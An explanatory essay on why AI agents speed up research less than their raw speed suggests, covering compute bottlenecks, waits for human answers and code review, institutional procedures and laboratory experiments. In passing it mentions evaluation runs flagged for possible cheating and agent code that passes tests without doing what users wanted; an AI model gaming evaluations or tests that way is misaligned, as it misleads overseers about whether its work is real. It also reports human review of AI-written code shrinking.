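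An agent-workday measures how long agents run, not how much they get done. At 5.7 agent-workdays a day, each researcher has the equivalent of nearly two agents running around the clock. Some of those hours go into attempts that fail. If the count includes waiting time, an agent that watches a training run for eight hours adds a full workday. A figure of 3.1 agent-workdays also doesn't mean that a single project moves 3.1 times as fast, because many of the agents run side by side. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that by mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at peak times.

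The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company's supply of chips had also grown. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this makes it difficult to tell how much of the increase came from agents.

The October success rates given earlier, 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks, come from OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. In March, the rates were 23% and 13%. OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. In September, OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to step in.

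The rates also differ by activity. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the August to October figures for the broader categories.

| Activity | Success without help | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | OpenAI |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | *ИИ-агенты OpenAI* |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% | TechRadar |
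| Analysis (broad category) | 58% | TechRadar |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% | TechRadar |
| Launching training runs | 35% | OpenAI |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% | *ИИ-агенты OpenAI* |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% | OpenAI |

Agents are thus much better at watching a training run than at starting one. The researcher can launch a single overnight run herself before she leaves and let the agent monitor it. In the six-run project, the agent would have to launch the other five on its own. Its chance of managing all five is surely higher than the 0.5% it would have if each launch independently had a 35% chance of success, because the launches are much alike and an agent with a working example to copy should do better. But a failed launch at 7 p.m. can waste the whole night, so it is worth having the agent practise a launch while someone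 is still there to help.

### Whether computing power limits faster research

Waiting for computer jobs may limit a whole company as well as a single project. Researchers need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas. If AI makes them ten times as fast but the company has the same number of chips, they will soon have more ideas than they can test. OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks disappear.

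Economists would describe this with a formula for how well one input can replace another:

Y = [a · C^ρ + (1 − a) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*Y* is the pace of research, *C* the computing power and *L* the research labour, all set to 1 at today's levels. The weight *a* measures how much computing matters, and *ρ* measures how easily labour can replace it. If *ρ* is below zero, adding labour alone can't raise the pace above a^(1/ρ). With *a* at one half, this ceiling is 2 times today's pace when *ρ* is −1, 5.7 times when it is −0.4, and 32 times when it is −0.2. If *ρ* is zero or higher, there is no ceiling. The dispute is largely about the value of *ρ*, which nobody has measured well.

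Erdil and others at Epoch AI have argued that computing power and research labour are complements, meaning that each is much less useful without the other, so automating research without adding chips would soon reach a limit. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, replied in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He argued that estimates of *ρ* come from ordinary industries and tell us little about what would happen with vastly more labour. He also argued that better researchers could get more out of the same chips by designing smaller experiments and choosing them more carefully. And if research depended on experiments close to the size of the largest models, progress should have slowed as those models grew and companies could run fewer such experiments, but he sees no sign that it did.

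Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily labour and computing can replace each other, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour appeared to replace computing fairly easily. When they allowed for the growing size of the leading models, labour appeared to be a poor substitute. The data therefore don't settle the dispute, and the answer depends on how large an experiment has to be for researchers to learn something useful from it.

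Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland approached the question with a thought experiment, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. They imagine three companies with the same total computing, measured in chip-years:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
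| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Nvidia H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they experience one year as 50. Its staff are also as good as the best in the world, while SlowCorp's are no better than the median at a leading AI company. Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve much less in its week than NormalCorp does in its year. If losing time and people reduces progress that much, gaining them should increase it a lot too. Anyone who thinks faster researchers would achieve little more has to explain why today's companies happen to be at the point where cutting labour would slow progress a lot but adding it would barely help.

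One possible explanation is that companies choose how many people to hire and how many chips to buy, and have reason to avoid a large surplus of either. Returns can also diminish gradually, without any special point. The comparison is also a weak guide to elapsed time, because giving each company the same number of chip-years assumes that a job can always run on more chips in proportionally less time. For AutomatedCorp's 50 years to fit into one calendar year, a ten-hour training run would have to finish in 12 minutes on 50 times as many chips. But adding chips eventually stops speeding up training, just as Erdil found for generating text. If the run still takes ten hours, a researcher who thinks 50 times as fast experiences it as a wait of almost three weeks.

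In the NanoGPT speedrun, a training run takes less than two minutes, so waiting did little to hold the AI models back. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 each on computing and running costs. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. METR estimates that people need about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement. The models started from a version that people had already improved dozens of times, so easy gains were scarce. Still, these models seem to have been limited more by a lack of good ideas than by a lack of computing.

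Newer models may have changed that balance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines a whole company from the inside. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos…* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was sure that faster growth in computing was not the reason, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with much uncertainty.

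The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Taken literally, a 12-fold gain in labour and a twofold gain overall would mean, by Amdahl's law, that about 45% of the process had not sped up. Waiting for experiments could be part of that. But the 12 comes largely from informal polls on Slack, which METR considers very weak evidence, so exaggeration may explain most of the gap.

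METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check how close Anthropic's researchers are to running out of chips.

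## Waiting for people and institutions

An agent may have to wait for a person to answer a question or review its work, or for an institution to complete a procedure, such as issuing a permit. METR's contractors had none of these waits, so this time usually belongs in *R*, the added waits. If the estimate of human time already includes it, it belongs in *w* instead.

### Waiting for an answer

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify why the agent stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed Claude Code turns. The five most common reasons make up 92% of the total. A person could prevent many of these stops before the run starts.

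| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Possible remedy before the run |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Say which matters more, such as speed or simplicity |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Give the agent access to the logs and tests |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Write fuller instructions |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | Grant the access |
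| To get approval before acting | 11% | Approve some kinds of action in advance |

Questions about which approach to take are the hardest to prevent, because they often arise only after the agent has looked into the problem. Harder tasks also raise more questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This fits OpenAI's finding that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully needed a person to step in.

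Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is a large improvement for someone at a desk, but it helps much less with an overnight run, where a single question can stop the work until morning. If every intervention were a question that stopped the agent, and questions came up at random, the chance of a session with no questions would be e^(−3.3), or about 4%, up from 0.5% at the earlier rate. For an 80% chance of a night without questions, the average would have to fall to 0.22. The actual chance is probably higher than this model predicts, because some interventions are people interrupting the agent to correct it, and because questions tend to cluster in difficult sessions.

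Better instructions seem to help a little. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions. The agent took about five actions per message from a novice and 12 per message from an expert in the subject. The gap appeared in every kind of work. After allowing for the kind of work, the value of the task and other factors, each step on the five-point scale of expertise added 9% to the number of actions per message, or about 40% from novice to expert.

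How long an agent waits for an answer depends mostly on whether anyone is there to give one. In Zhu and colleagues' logs of 43 developers, the median gap before the developer's next message was 1.4 minutes, but one gap in ten lasted more than 20.6 minutes and one in a hundred more than 13.9 hours. The mean was 46.7 minutes. Ten questions asked one after another would take 14 minutes to answer at the median but nearly eight hours at the mean. The mean is the right figure for estimating a total because it includes the few long gaps that make up most of the waiting. It probably overstates how long people take to answer a question, though, because the gaps include sessions that developers left open after getting what they wanted.

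Email shows the same pattern. *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015) studied 187 million messages between pairs of Yahoo Mail users. Half of the replies came within 47 minutes and more than 90% within a day, but the mean reply time was 19 hours. Replies were slower at night and at weekends, and longer messages generally took longer to answer, which is a reason for an agent to keep its questions short. The pairs wrote to each other regularly, and the figures exclude messages that got no reply.

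Some answers never come, including on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that someone else has to accept, or "merge". *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026) found that after a pull request stalled, reviewers engaged with the same contributor again only about 21% of the time. An agent that will run unattended therefore needs a deadline for each question and an instruction for what to do when it passes.

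### Waiting for a review

A review takes longer than the reviewer spends reading, because other work is waiting too. Suppose a reviewer can handle *μ* items a day and *λ* items arrive, with both the arrivals and the reviewing times varying at random. Let *D* be the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review. During that time *λD* further items arrive, so in a steady state a new item finds about *λD* others ahead of it. Each of them takes 1/*μ* days, and so does the new item, so D = (λD + 1)/μ. Solving for *D* gives:

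D = 1/(μ − λ)

For a reviewer who can handle eight items in an eight-hour day:

| Items arriving per day | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to a finished review |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 0.25 days (2 working hours) |
| 6 | 75% | 0.5 days |
| 7 | 88% | 1 day |
| 7.6 | 95% | 2.5 days |
| 7.9 | 99% | 10 days |
| 8 or more | 100% | grows without limit |

A review takes an hour on average in every row. When 7.6 items arrive a day, an item waits in the queue for an average of 19 working hours before its review, and one item in ten takes more than 5.8 working days in total.

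A fast agent can fill such a queue by itself. Suppose four colleagues each send the reviewer one item a day, and one of them starts using an agent that produces four a day. The reviewer now gets seven items a day, and everyone's work takes four times as long to get through review. If the agent produces five a day, the backlog never stops growing.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer asked its engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged, with the help of AI. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

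By the formula, a reviewer who was busy 45% of the time would take 5.5 times as long to return each item if the work doubled. Measured delays grew much less. Among pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and 73 hours in 2026. These times run from the first saved piece of code to the final decision, so they include some of the time spent writing the code.

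The delays stayed moderate because the company sent a smaller share of its work to careful human review. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Since the volume of pull requests tripled, the number of commented reviews grew to only about 1.7 times its earlier level, not much more than the growth in reviewers. Automated review rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The median reviewer commented on only about three pull requests a month throughout, so much of the delay was probably time before the reviewer started the review, rather than a queue of the kind in the formula.

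The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that this measure can miss defects and code that is hard to maintain.

Other organisations also seem to be reviewing less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Among the heaviest users of agents, the share of pull requests that another person formally reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Among projects active throughout the period, the share fell less, to 40%.

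*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, each agent's pull requests were merged faster on average than people's, perhaps because they were smaller and more focused. At the company in He and colleagues' study, however, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than others of the same size by the same author. The results may differ partly because many open-source pull requests are merged without review. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 57.7% of the agents' merged pull requests took six minutes or less to merge.

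Rejected work usually waits longer for a decision than accepted work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' attempts to make programs run faster. The median time to a decision was 1.2 hours for accepted changes and 24.3 hours for rejected ones, and 26% of rejections took more than a week. Some of those long waits ended without a human decision, because the agent Devin closes its own pull requests after a period of inactivity. An agent that needs several attempts can therefore spend far more time waiting for reviews than working.

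Automated reviewers shorten the wait when the rules allow them. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) measured how soon these reviewers start. For comparison, *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) timed merged changes to vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models.

| Wait | Median | 90th percentile | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
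| First automated review | 1–5 min | not given | *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* |
| Next message from a developer | 1.4 min | 21 min | Zhu and colleagues |
| Reply to an email | 47 min | under a day | Kooti and colleagues |
| Merge of an agent's pull request that drew a review or comment | 2.2 h | not given | *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* |
| Merge of a change to SGLang | 15 h | 14.3 days | *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* |
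| Merge of a change to vLLM | 25 h | 16.8 days | The same |

The median wait for a vLLM change is about a day, but one change in ten takes more than two weeks. The 90th percentile is therefore the better value for *R* when a deadline matters.

Reviews also limit how much finished work faster coding produces. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. Developers who adopted the full range of AI tools saved 180% more changes to their code, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. They propose that the gains shrink because people still have to do the later steps, such as reviewing changes and launching the product.

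They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. This corresponds to *ρ* = −3 in the previous section's formula for computing power and research labour. With equal weights, unlimited AI output would raise the total by only 26%. That is close to the measured 30%, though partly by chance, since their own model has several layers. Release counts are also an indirect measure of waiting, because a release can contain more changes than before and developers may have no reason to publish more often.

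METR's evaluations show the same limit on a smaller scale. The runs take a day, but the whole evaluation takes one to two weeks. Several reviewers have to check the runs flagged for possible cheating and settle any changes to the scores, and METR also checks whether the agent had a large enough token budget. If the runs took no time, a seven-day evaluation would take six days and a 14-day one 13, a speedup of 8% to 17%.

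### Waiting for an institution

Identity checks, purchasing, building permits, ethics reviews and drug approvals follow procedures that the agent's operator cannot change. The time they take may include a queue, the officials' work and a fixed period, such as time for the public to object. More staff or better software could shorten the queue and the work, but only a change in the rules can shorten the fixed period. Processing times differ so much between offices and countries that the best value for *R* comes from the recent processing times of the office that will handle the application.

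Many institutions also decide on fixed dates, so an agent that finishes early gets an earlier decision only if it meets an earlier deadline. Suppose an ethics committee meets every 28 days, and an application takes 80 human hours to prepare. A person who starts on a Monday finishes on day 12, while an agent at *s* = 5 finishes on the first day. If the committee's deadline is on day 15, both applications go to the same meeting. If the deadline is on day 5, the agent gets its decision four weeks earlier. If the deadline is equally likely to fall on any of the 28 days, the chance that it falls before day 12 and the agent saves four weeks is 11/28, or about 39%.

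A rejected application may have to wait for another meeting, so the success rate matters more than speed. If each application has an independent 50% chance of approval, the agent needs two meetings on average. At 80%, it needs 1.25, which saves an average of 21 days if meetings are 28 days apart. An agent with a day to spare before the deadline is better off checking the application again than submitting it early.

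In *AI as normal technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that limits of this kind will set the pace of AI's effects on the whole economy. They predict that these effects will take decades, however fast AI methods improve. One reason is safety, which they illustrate by comparing self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Both improve through repeated trials, but AlphaZero needed a few hours and self-driving cars took more than two decades, because a car cannot safely make millions of mistakes on public roads. They expect society to restrict experiments on people in the same way, from drug tests to economic policy.

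Another reason is that organisations have to change how they work. Electric generators had little effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings and jobs around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor also think some delay is desirable. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which restates their argument, says that many of the limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the AI systems.

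*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to the essay, accepts that adoption is slow and that institutions constrain it, especially where safety matters, but argues that the essay understates AI's impact. A more direct objection is that institutions change their procedures when waiting becomes expensive, or that work moves to places where approval is quicker. The company that He and colleagues studied did change its procedures, and automated review overtook human review within months. There is also some sign that agents have spread first where checks are quick, since software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions that agents take through Anthropic's public service for developers. But that could equally be because programmers built these tools and tried them first.

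But the software company had set the rule that it relaxed. A firm waiting for a drug approval can't change the regulator's rules, and the regulator bears much of the blame if a faster procedure lets a dangerous drug through. Waits are therefore likely to shrink first inside organisations that both set the rule and suffer from the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest where one body waits and another decides. The dispute makes no difference to a run that starts tonight, because the procedure will be the same tomorrow morning. It matters for forecasts several years ahead, which should not assume that today's *R* stays fixed.

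### What an agent can do while it waits

In many current uses, the wait does little harm. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) describes 20 deployed agents in detail, and 15 of them could take minutes or longer to respond. Seven of those 15 had human reviewers who worked without tight deadlines. Without an agent, the same work would often have taken people days.

When the wait does matter, the simplest remedy is to have the agent ask its questions early. In the *SWE-Clar* (2026) test, an agent reads an incomplete description of some software, questions a simulated client until it chooses to stop, and then has to build the software without further guidance. Someone leaving at 6 p.m. can similarly start the run at 5 p.m. and tell the agent to ask all its questions in the first hour. This won't catch questions that come up only during the work.

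After asking, the agent can continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer. It can also guess the answer and go on. Suppose the reply takes *W* hours and the remaining work takes *A* hours. The guess is right with probability *q*, and undoing a wrong one takes *C* hours. If the agent starts again as soon as the reply shows that it was wrong, the average time saved is:

q · (the smaller of W and A) − (1 − q) · C

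Whether an agent should guess instead of waiting for an answer depends as much on how easily it can undo its work as on how confident it is. If the wait is eight hours, six hours of work remain, the guess has a 70% chance of being right and a mistake takes an hour to undo, guessing saves 3.9 hours on average. It would still save time with a 15% chance of being right, because the agent would otherwise do nothing all night. If a wrong guess took 20 hours to undo, the agent would need to be at least 77% sure.

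If the question has two possible answers and the remaining work takes four hours, the agent can prepare both versions during an eight-hour wait instead of guessing, and the person can choose one in the morning. This doubles the cost of running the model but saves the full four hours.

*CONTRA* (2026) decides which questions an agent should ask. It writes programs based on different answers to a question and runs them to see whether they behave differently. If they don't, the agent doesn't need to ask. Across four coding agents, with a limit of five questions, this method identified the necessary questions better than three others.

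The formula also assumes that the agent knows it is guessing and that someone will correct it. *CONTRA* reports that methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions. The agent then builds on an unconfirmed interpretation, and its code may pass tests based on that interpretation without doing what the user wanted. The mistake can stay hidden until someone uses the result, and by then the agent may have built a great deal on top of it.

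Some actions, such as sending an email to a customer, can't be undone, so they should wait for a person's approval however confident the agent is. Claude rated 0.8% of agents' actions through Anthropic's public service as apparently irreversible, which would average eight in a run of 1,000 actions. The agent can prepare these actions overnight for a person to approve in the morning. If the rest of the work depends on the result of one, such as the customer's reply, the run has to stop there.

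## Waiting for physical processes

Cells grow, chemicals react and parcels travel at the same speed whether a human or an AI agent is waiting for them. Like waits for people, these waits are missing from METR's tasks and usually belong in *R*.

### What sets the length of the wait

Some waits depend on chemistry or biology. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a laboratory where OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments and robots carried them out. The experimental mixtures normally needed 20 hours at 30°C to produce a protein. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and trained as a biologist, writes that growing cells or waiting for a reaction can take days or weeks, and that animal experiments can take months.

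A shortage of machines can add to the wait. The reaction takes 20 hours, but some mixtures stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy. More machines could remove the extra delay, but they would not shorten the reaction.

Transport adds to the wait when a project needs something that isn't on site. In the second of six rounds of experiments, GPT-5 suggested many chemicals that the laboratory didn't have. The staff bought the ones they could find for sale, and GPT-5 could use them from the third or fourth round. A larger stock would have avoided some of that delay.

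Other waits last as long as the period being studied. A study of whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years. Amodei notes that studies of long-term outcomes can take decades. He thinks AI could help double the human lifespan within five to ten years, but that it may be hard to know by then whether it has. A measurement that reliably predicted how fast a person was ageing would considerably shorten studies of lifespan.

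### Ten rounds of laboratory work

Suppose a project takes ten rounds of experiments, each with three days of design and analysis and 11 days of laboratory work. A person needs 140 days. An agent at *s* = 10 does the thinking for each round in 0.3 days and finishes in 113 days, only 1.24 times as fast. (This treats the three days as continuous work. If they contain 24 working hours, the agent needs 2.4 hours per round and finishes in 111 days.)

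If the agent also chooses its experiments well enough to need only five rounds, it finishes in 56.5 days, about 2.5 times as fast as the person. Most of that gain comes from choosing better experiments, since a person who made the same choices would finish in 70 days. Better choices save more time because they can eliminate entire 14-day rounds, whereas thinking faster shortens only three days of each round.

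| Change to the project | Person | Agent at s = 10 | Infinitely fast agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 140 days | 113 days | 110 days |
| Laboratory work cut to 10 days per round | 130 days | 103 days | 100 days |
| Laboratory work cut to 5.5 days per round | 85 days | 58 days | 55 days |
| Half as many rounds | 70 days | 56.5 days | 55 days |
| Half as many rounds, each with 5.5 days of laboratory work | 42.5 days | 29 days | 27.5 days |
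| One round in five fails and has to be repeated | 175 days | 141 days | 137.5 days |

The last row shows how much time mistakes add. If one in five of the agent's rounds fails and none of the person's do, the agent at *s* = 10 takes as long as the person.

A fast agent can therefore gain more by thinking longer than by finishing early. Suppose it spends a full day thinking in each round instead of 0.3 days, enough for as much thinking as a person does in ten days. If the extra thinking eliminates one of the ten rounds, the project takes 9 × 12 = 108 days instead of 113, but if it eliminates none, the project takes 120 days.

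### OpenAI and Ginkgo's automated laboratory

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks jointly ran the study by Smith and colleagues on cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a liquid extracted from broken-up cells instead of in living ones. GPT-5's task was to find a recipe that made a fluorescent test protein at the lowest cost per gram.

GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells. Each plate held four copies of each of 78 mixtures, plus samples for comparison. A program checked that the laboratory could physically make each plate. Robots then mixed the ingredients, incubated the plates and measured how brightly they glowed. GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. People mainly prepared, loaded and unloaded supplies.

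Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory ran 480 of these plates, with 29,527 different mixtures. The cheapest recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the $698 for the best published one.

The six rounds took about a month each on average. The last three took two months together, or about 20 days each, and one 20-hour incubation is only about 4% of that. Six incubations, one per round, would take five days in total. The rest of the time presumably went on work such as running large batches of plates through shared machines, testing chemicals by hand, buying new ones and improving the cell extract. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* describes repeated rounds of experiments as the bottleneck in much of life science. In this project, the chemical reactions took up little of the time, so better organisation and more machines could have shortened the rounds a great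 deal.

The study didn't measure how much time GPT-5 saved, because no human team did the same work with the same robots. It's also unclear how much of the cost reduction came from GPT-5. The largest improvement came in the fourth round, when the researchers changed several things at once. They gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools, more detailed results and the paper describing the best published recipe, and they started using better DNA and cell extract. Their standard mixture also contained less DNA and extract than the published recipe, which lowered the cost regardless of what GPT-5 chose. When they tried one of the new recipes on 12 other proteins, only six were produced in large enough amounts to show up on a standard gel test. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* also calls the limitations significant.

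GPT-5 produced twice as many designs as the laboratory needed, because some failed the automatic check that came before each experiment. Only two of the 480 plates that reached the robots had fundamental design flaws. In one, a unit conversion error left every well with nothing but two sugars, so no protein formed. A programmer can fix an error like that and rerun the code in seconds, but a laboratory has to wait for another incubation. The check is therefore much more valuable than it would be in software.

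### Getting more out of each round

Running experiments in parallel can reduce the number of rounds a project needs. Suppose the ten-round project is a search for the highest concentration of a chemical that a reaction tolerates, and the researcher wants to narrow the possible range to a thousandth of its original width. If the researcher tests one concentration at a time, each result halves the range, so the search takes ten rounds. Testing nine evenly spaced concentrations at once narrows the range to a tenth each round, so the search takes three rounds. In general, *m* tests per round narrow the range by a factor of (*m* + 1)^*n* after *n* rounds.

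| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests | Elapsed time at s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 113 days |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 34 days |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 23 days |
| 999 | 1 | 999 | 11 days |

The first few extra tests per round save most of the time. Going from one test to nine saves 79 days, but increasing the number to 19 saves no more because the search still takes three rounds. The times in the table hold only if every test gives a clear answer. In Smith and colleagues' study, copies of the same mixture at first often differed by more than 40%, so the laboratory needed several copies of each. Averaging four independent copies halves the random error but uses four times as many wells.

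Parallel tests help less when one experiment must produce something the next one needs, such as a new strain of bacteria. Amodei accepts that this happens but thinks many, perhaps most, of biology's major discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. That would increase the number of discoveries per year without shortening any single project.

Simulation and careful reasoning can make some experiments unnecessary. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, makes this case. Its examples include AI systems that learn to control robots, sometimes entirely in simulation, and engineers who plan a space probe far more carefully than software because they can't keep launching new versions. In another small example, GPT-5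 suggested several of the ingredients that made the best published recipe cheap before it saw the paper containing that recipe.

The website also cites general relativity. Astronomers waited eight years to test Einstein's theory during an eclipse, but the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, so the website argues that a better reasoner would not have needed to wait. Better reasoning can replace waiting only if someone has already collected the right data. Amodei points out that today's particle physicists have many theories but too little data to choose between them, and he doubts that superhuman intelligence would help them much, except perhaps to build a larger accelerator sooner.

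Simulations also can't forecast a chaotic system far ahead, because small errors grow exponentially. If an error grows tenfold every five days, a starting measurement a thousand times more precise extends a useful forecast by only 15 days.

Better instruments shorten laboratory work. Smith and colleagues incubated some plates for six hours instead of 20 by using a machine that shook them. The website's example is the Human Genome Project, where researchers used improved methods and equipment to map most of the genome in the project's last two years. But these improvements came so late that the project still took 13 years, about 13% less than the expected 15.

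### Fast minds in a slow world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that does what a human mind does, only much faster. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes a passage from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* about a human brain copied into a computer and run at 10,000 times its normal speed. It could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, it could watch the cup fall for several hours. (A fall of one metre takes 0.45 seconds, so 75 minutes is closer.)

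The book and thesis examples show how much faster such a mind could think, but that speed might not help when it has to wait for the physical world, as with the teacup. A thesis that depended on a year of experiments on mice would still take a year. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, mentions that a fast mind might partly cope with the slow world by being tiny or living in a virtual world.

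The economist Robin Hanson (2016) worked out that idea in detail in *The Age of Em*, which imagines an economy run by copied human brains, or ems. He expects a typical em to run about 1,000 times as fast as a person. The body that suits it best is smaller in the same proportion, a millimetre or two tall. An hour's journey across a city would feel like six weeks to it, so Hanson expects ems to make things locally and largely avoid space travel. Ems at this speed have to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to talk naturally, because a signal takes a ten-thousandth of a second to travel that far and back, which feels like a tenth of a second to them.

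A tiny body would help with building small machines or moving things short distances, but it wouldn't make a cell culture grow faster. Hanson thinks the speed of ems should add little to economic growth. He still expects the economy to double every few weeks, mainly because factories could make new workers as quickly as they make other equipment.

Sandberg (2018) expects the gap between thought and the physical world to widen. He argues that computing is still far from its physical limits, whereas communication and sensing have already reached their speed limits.

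Amodei counts the speed of the outside world among the main limits on very capable AI. He assumes AI systems will work 10 to 100 times as fast as people, based on how quickly models read and write. Like Erdil's comparison with typing, this probably overstates the speed ratio for whole tasks. But his forecast depends less on speed than on having many more talented researchers. He predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, and is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one. Experiments take a certain amount of time, and researchers have to repeat them a certain number of times to learn what they can't work out by reasoning. A treatment that needs eight consecutive rounds of six-month animal experiments takes four years, regardless of how many other projects run alongside it.

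Speed alone cannot produce the tenfold acceleration Amodei predicts. In the ten-round project, an agent ten times as fast as a person finished only 1.24 times as fast. His prediction therefore also depends on better choices and on more projects running at once. He points out that scientists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used for general gene editing. He thinks this would have happened sooner if more people had been good at making such connections.

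That is a good argument against assuming slow experiments explain every delay in biology. But CRISPR is a success chosen in hindsight. In the 1980s, many other bacterial oddities may have looked just as promising, and finding out which were useful would have taken laboratory time. The tenfold figure is a guess, as Amodei says, and he runs a company that sells AI.

His argument about clinical trials is easier to check. He attributes much of their length to drugs that barely work, because small benefits are hard to distinguish from chance. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Recruiting fewer patients takes less time, but a trial that measures five-year survival still has to last five years.

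### Whether physical work will speed up too

Some researchers also expect AI to make the physical economy much faster. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, published in AI Frontiers, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses US government data on what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. He estimates that its physical output would double roughly every year, instead of every few decades. *The industrial explosion* reaches a similar figure for today's physical technology, and suggests that microscopic robots could eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

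These growth rates also have physical limits. *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* illustrates one with a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to build and produces 10 a day. The panel takes ten days to produce the energy used to build it, which limits how fast an economy running on such panels could grow, even if everything else were free.

But while twice as many incubators can process twice as many plates, each plate still needs 20 hours. More machines can remove queues and allow more experiments in parallel, but this quickly stops helping, as in the search for the right concentration. Even if the economy doubled every year, a researcher who had to run ten experiments one after another might not finish any sooner.

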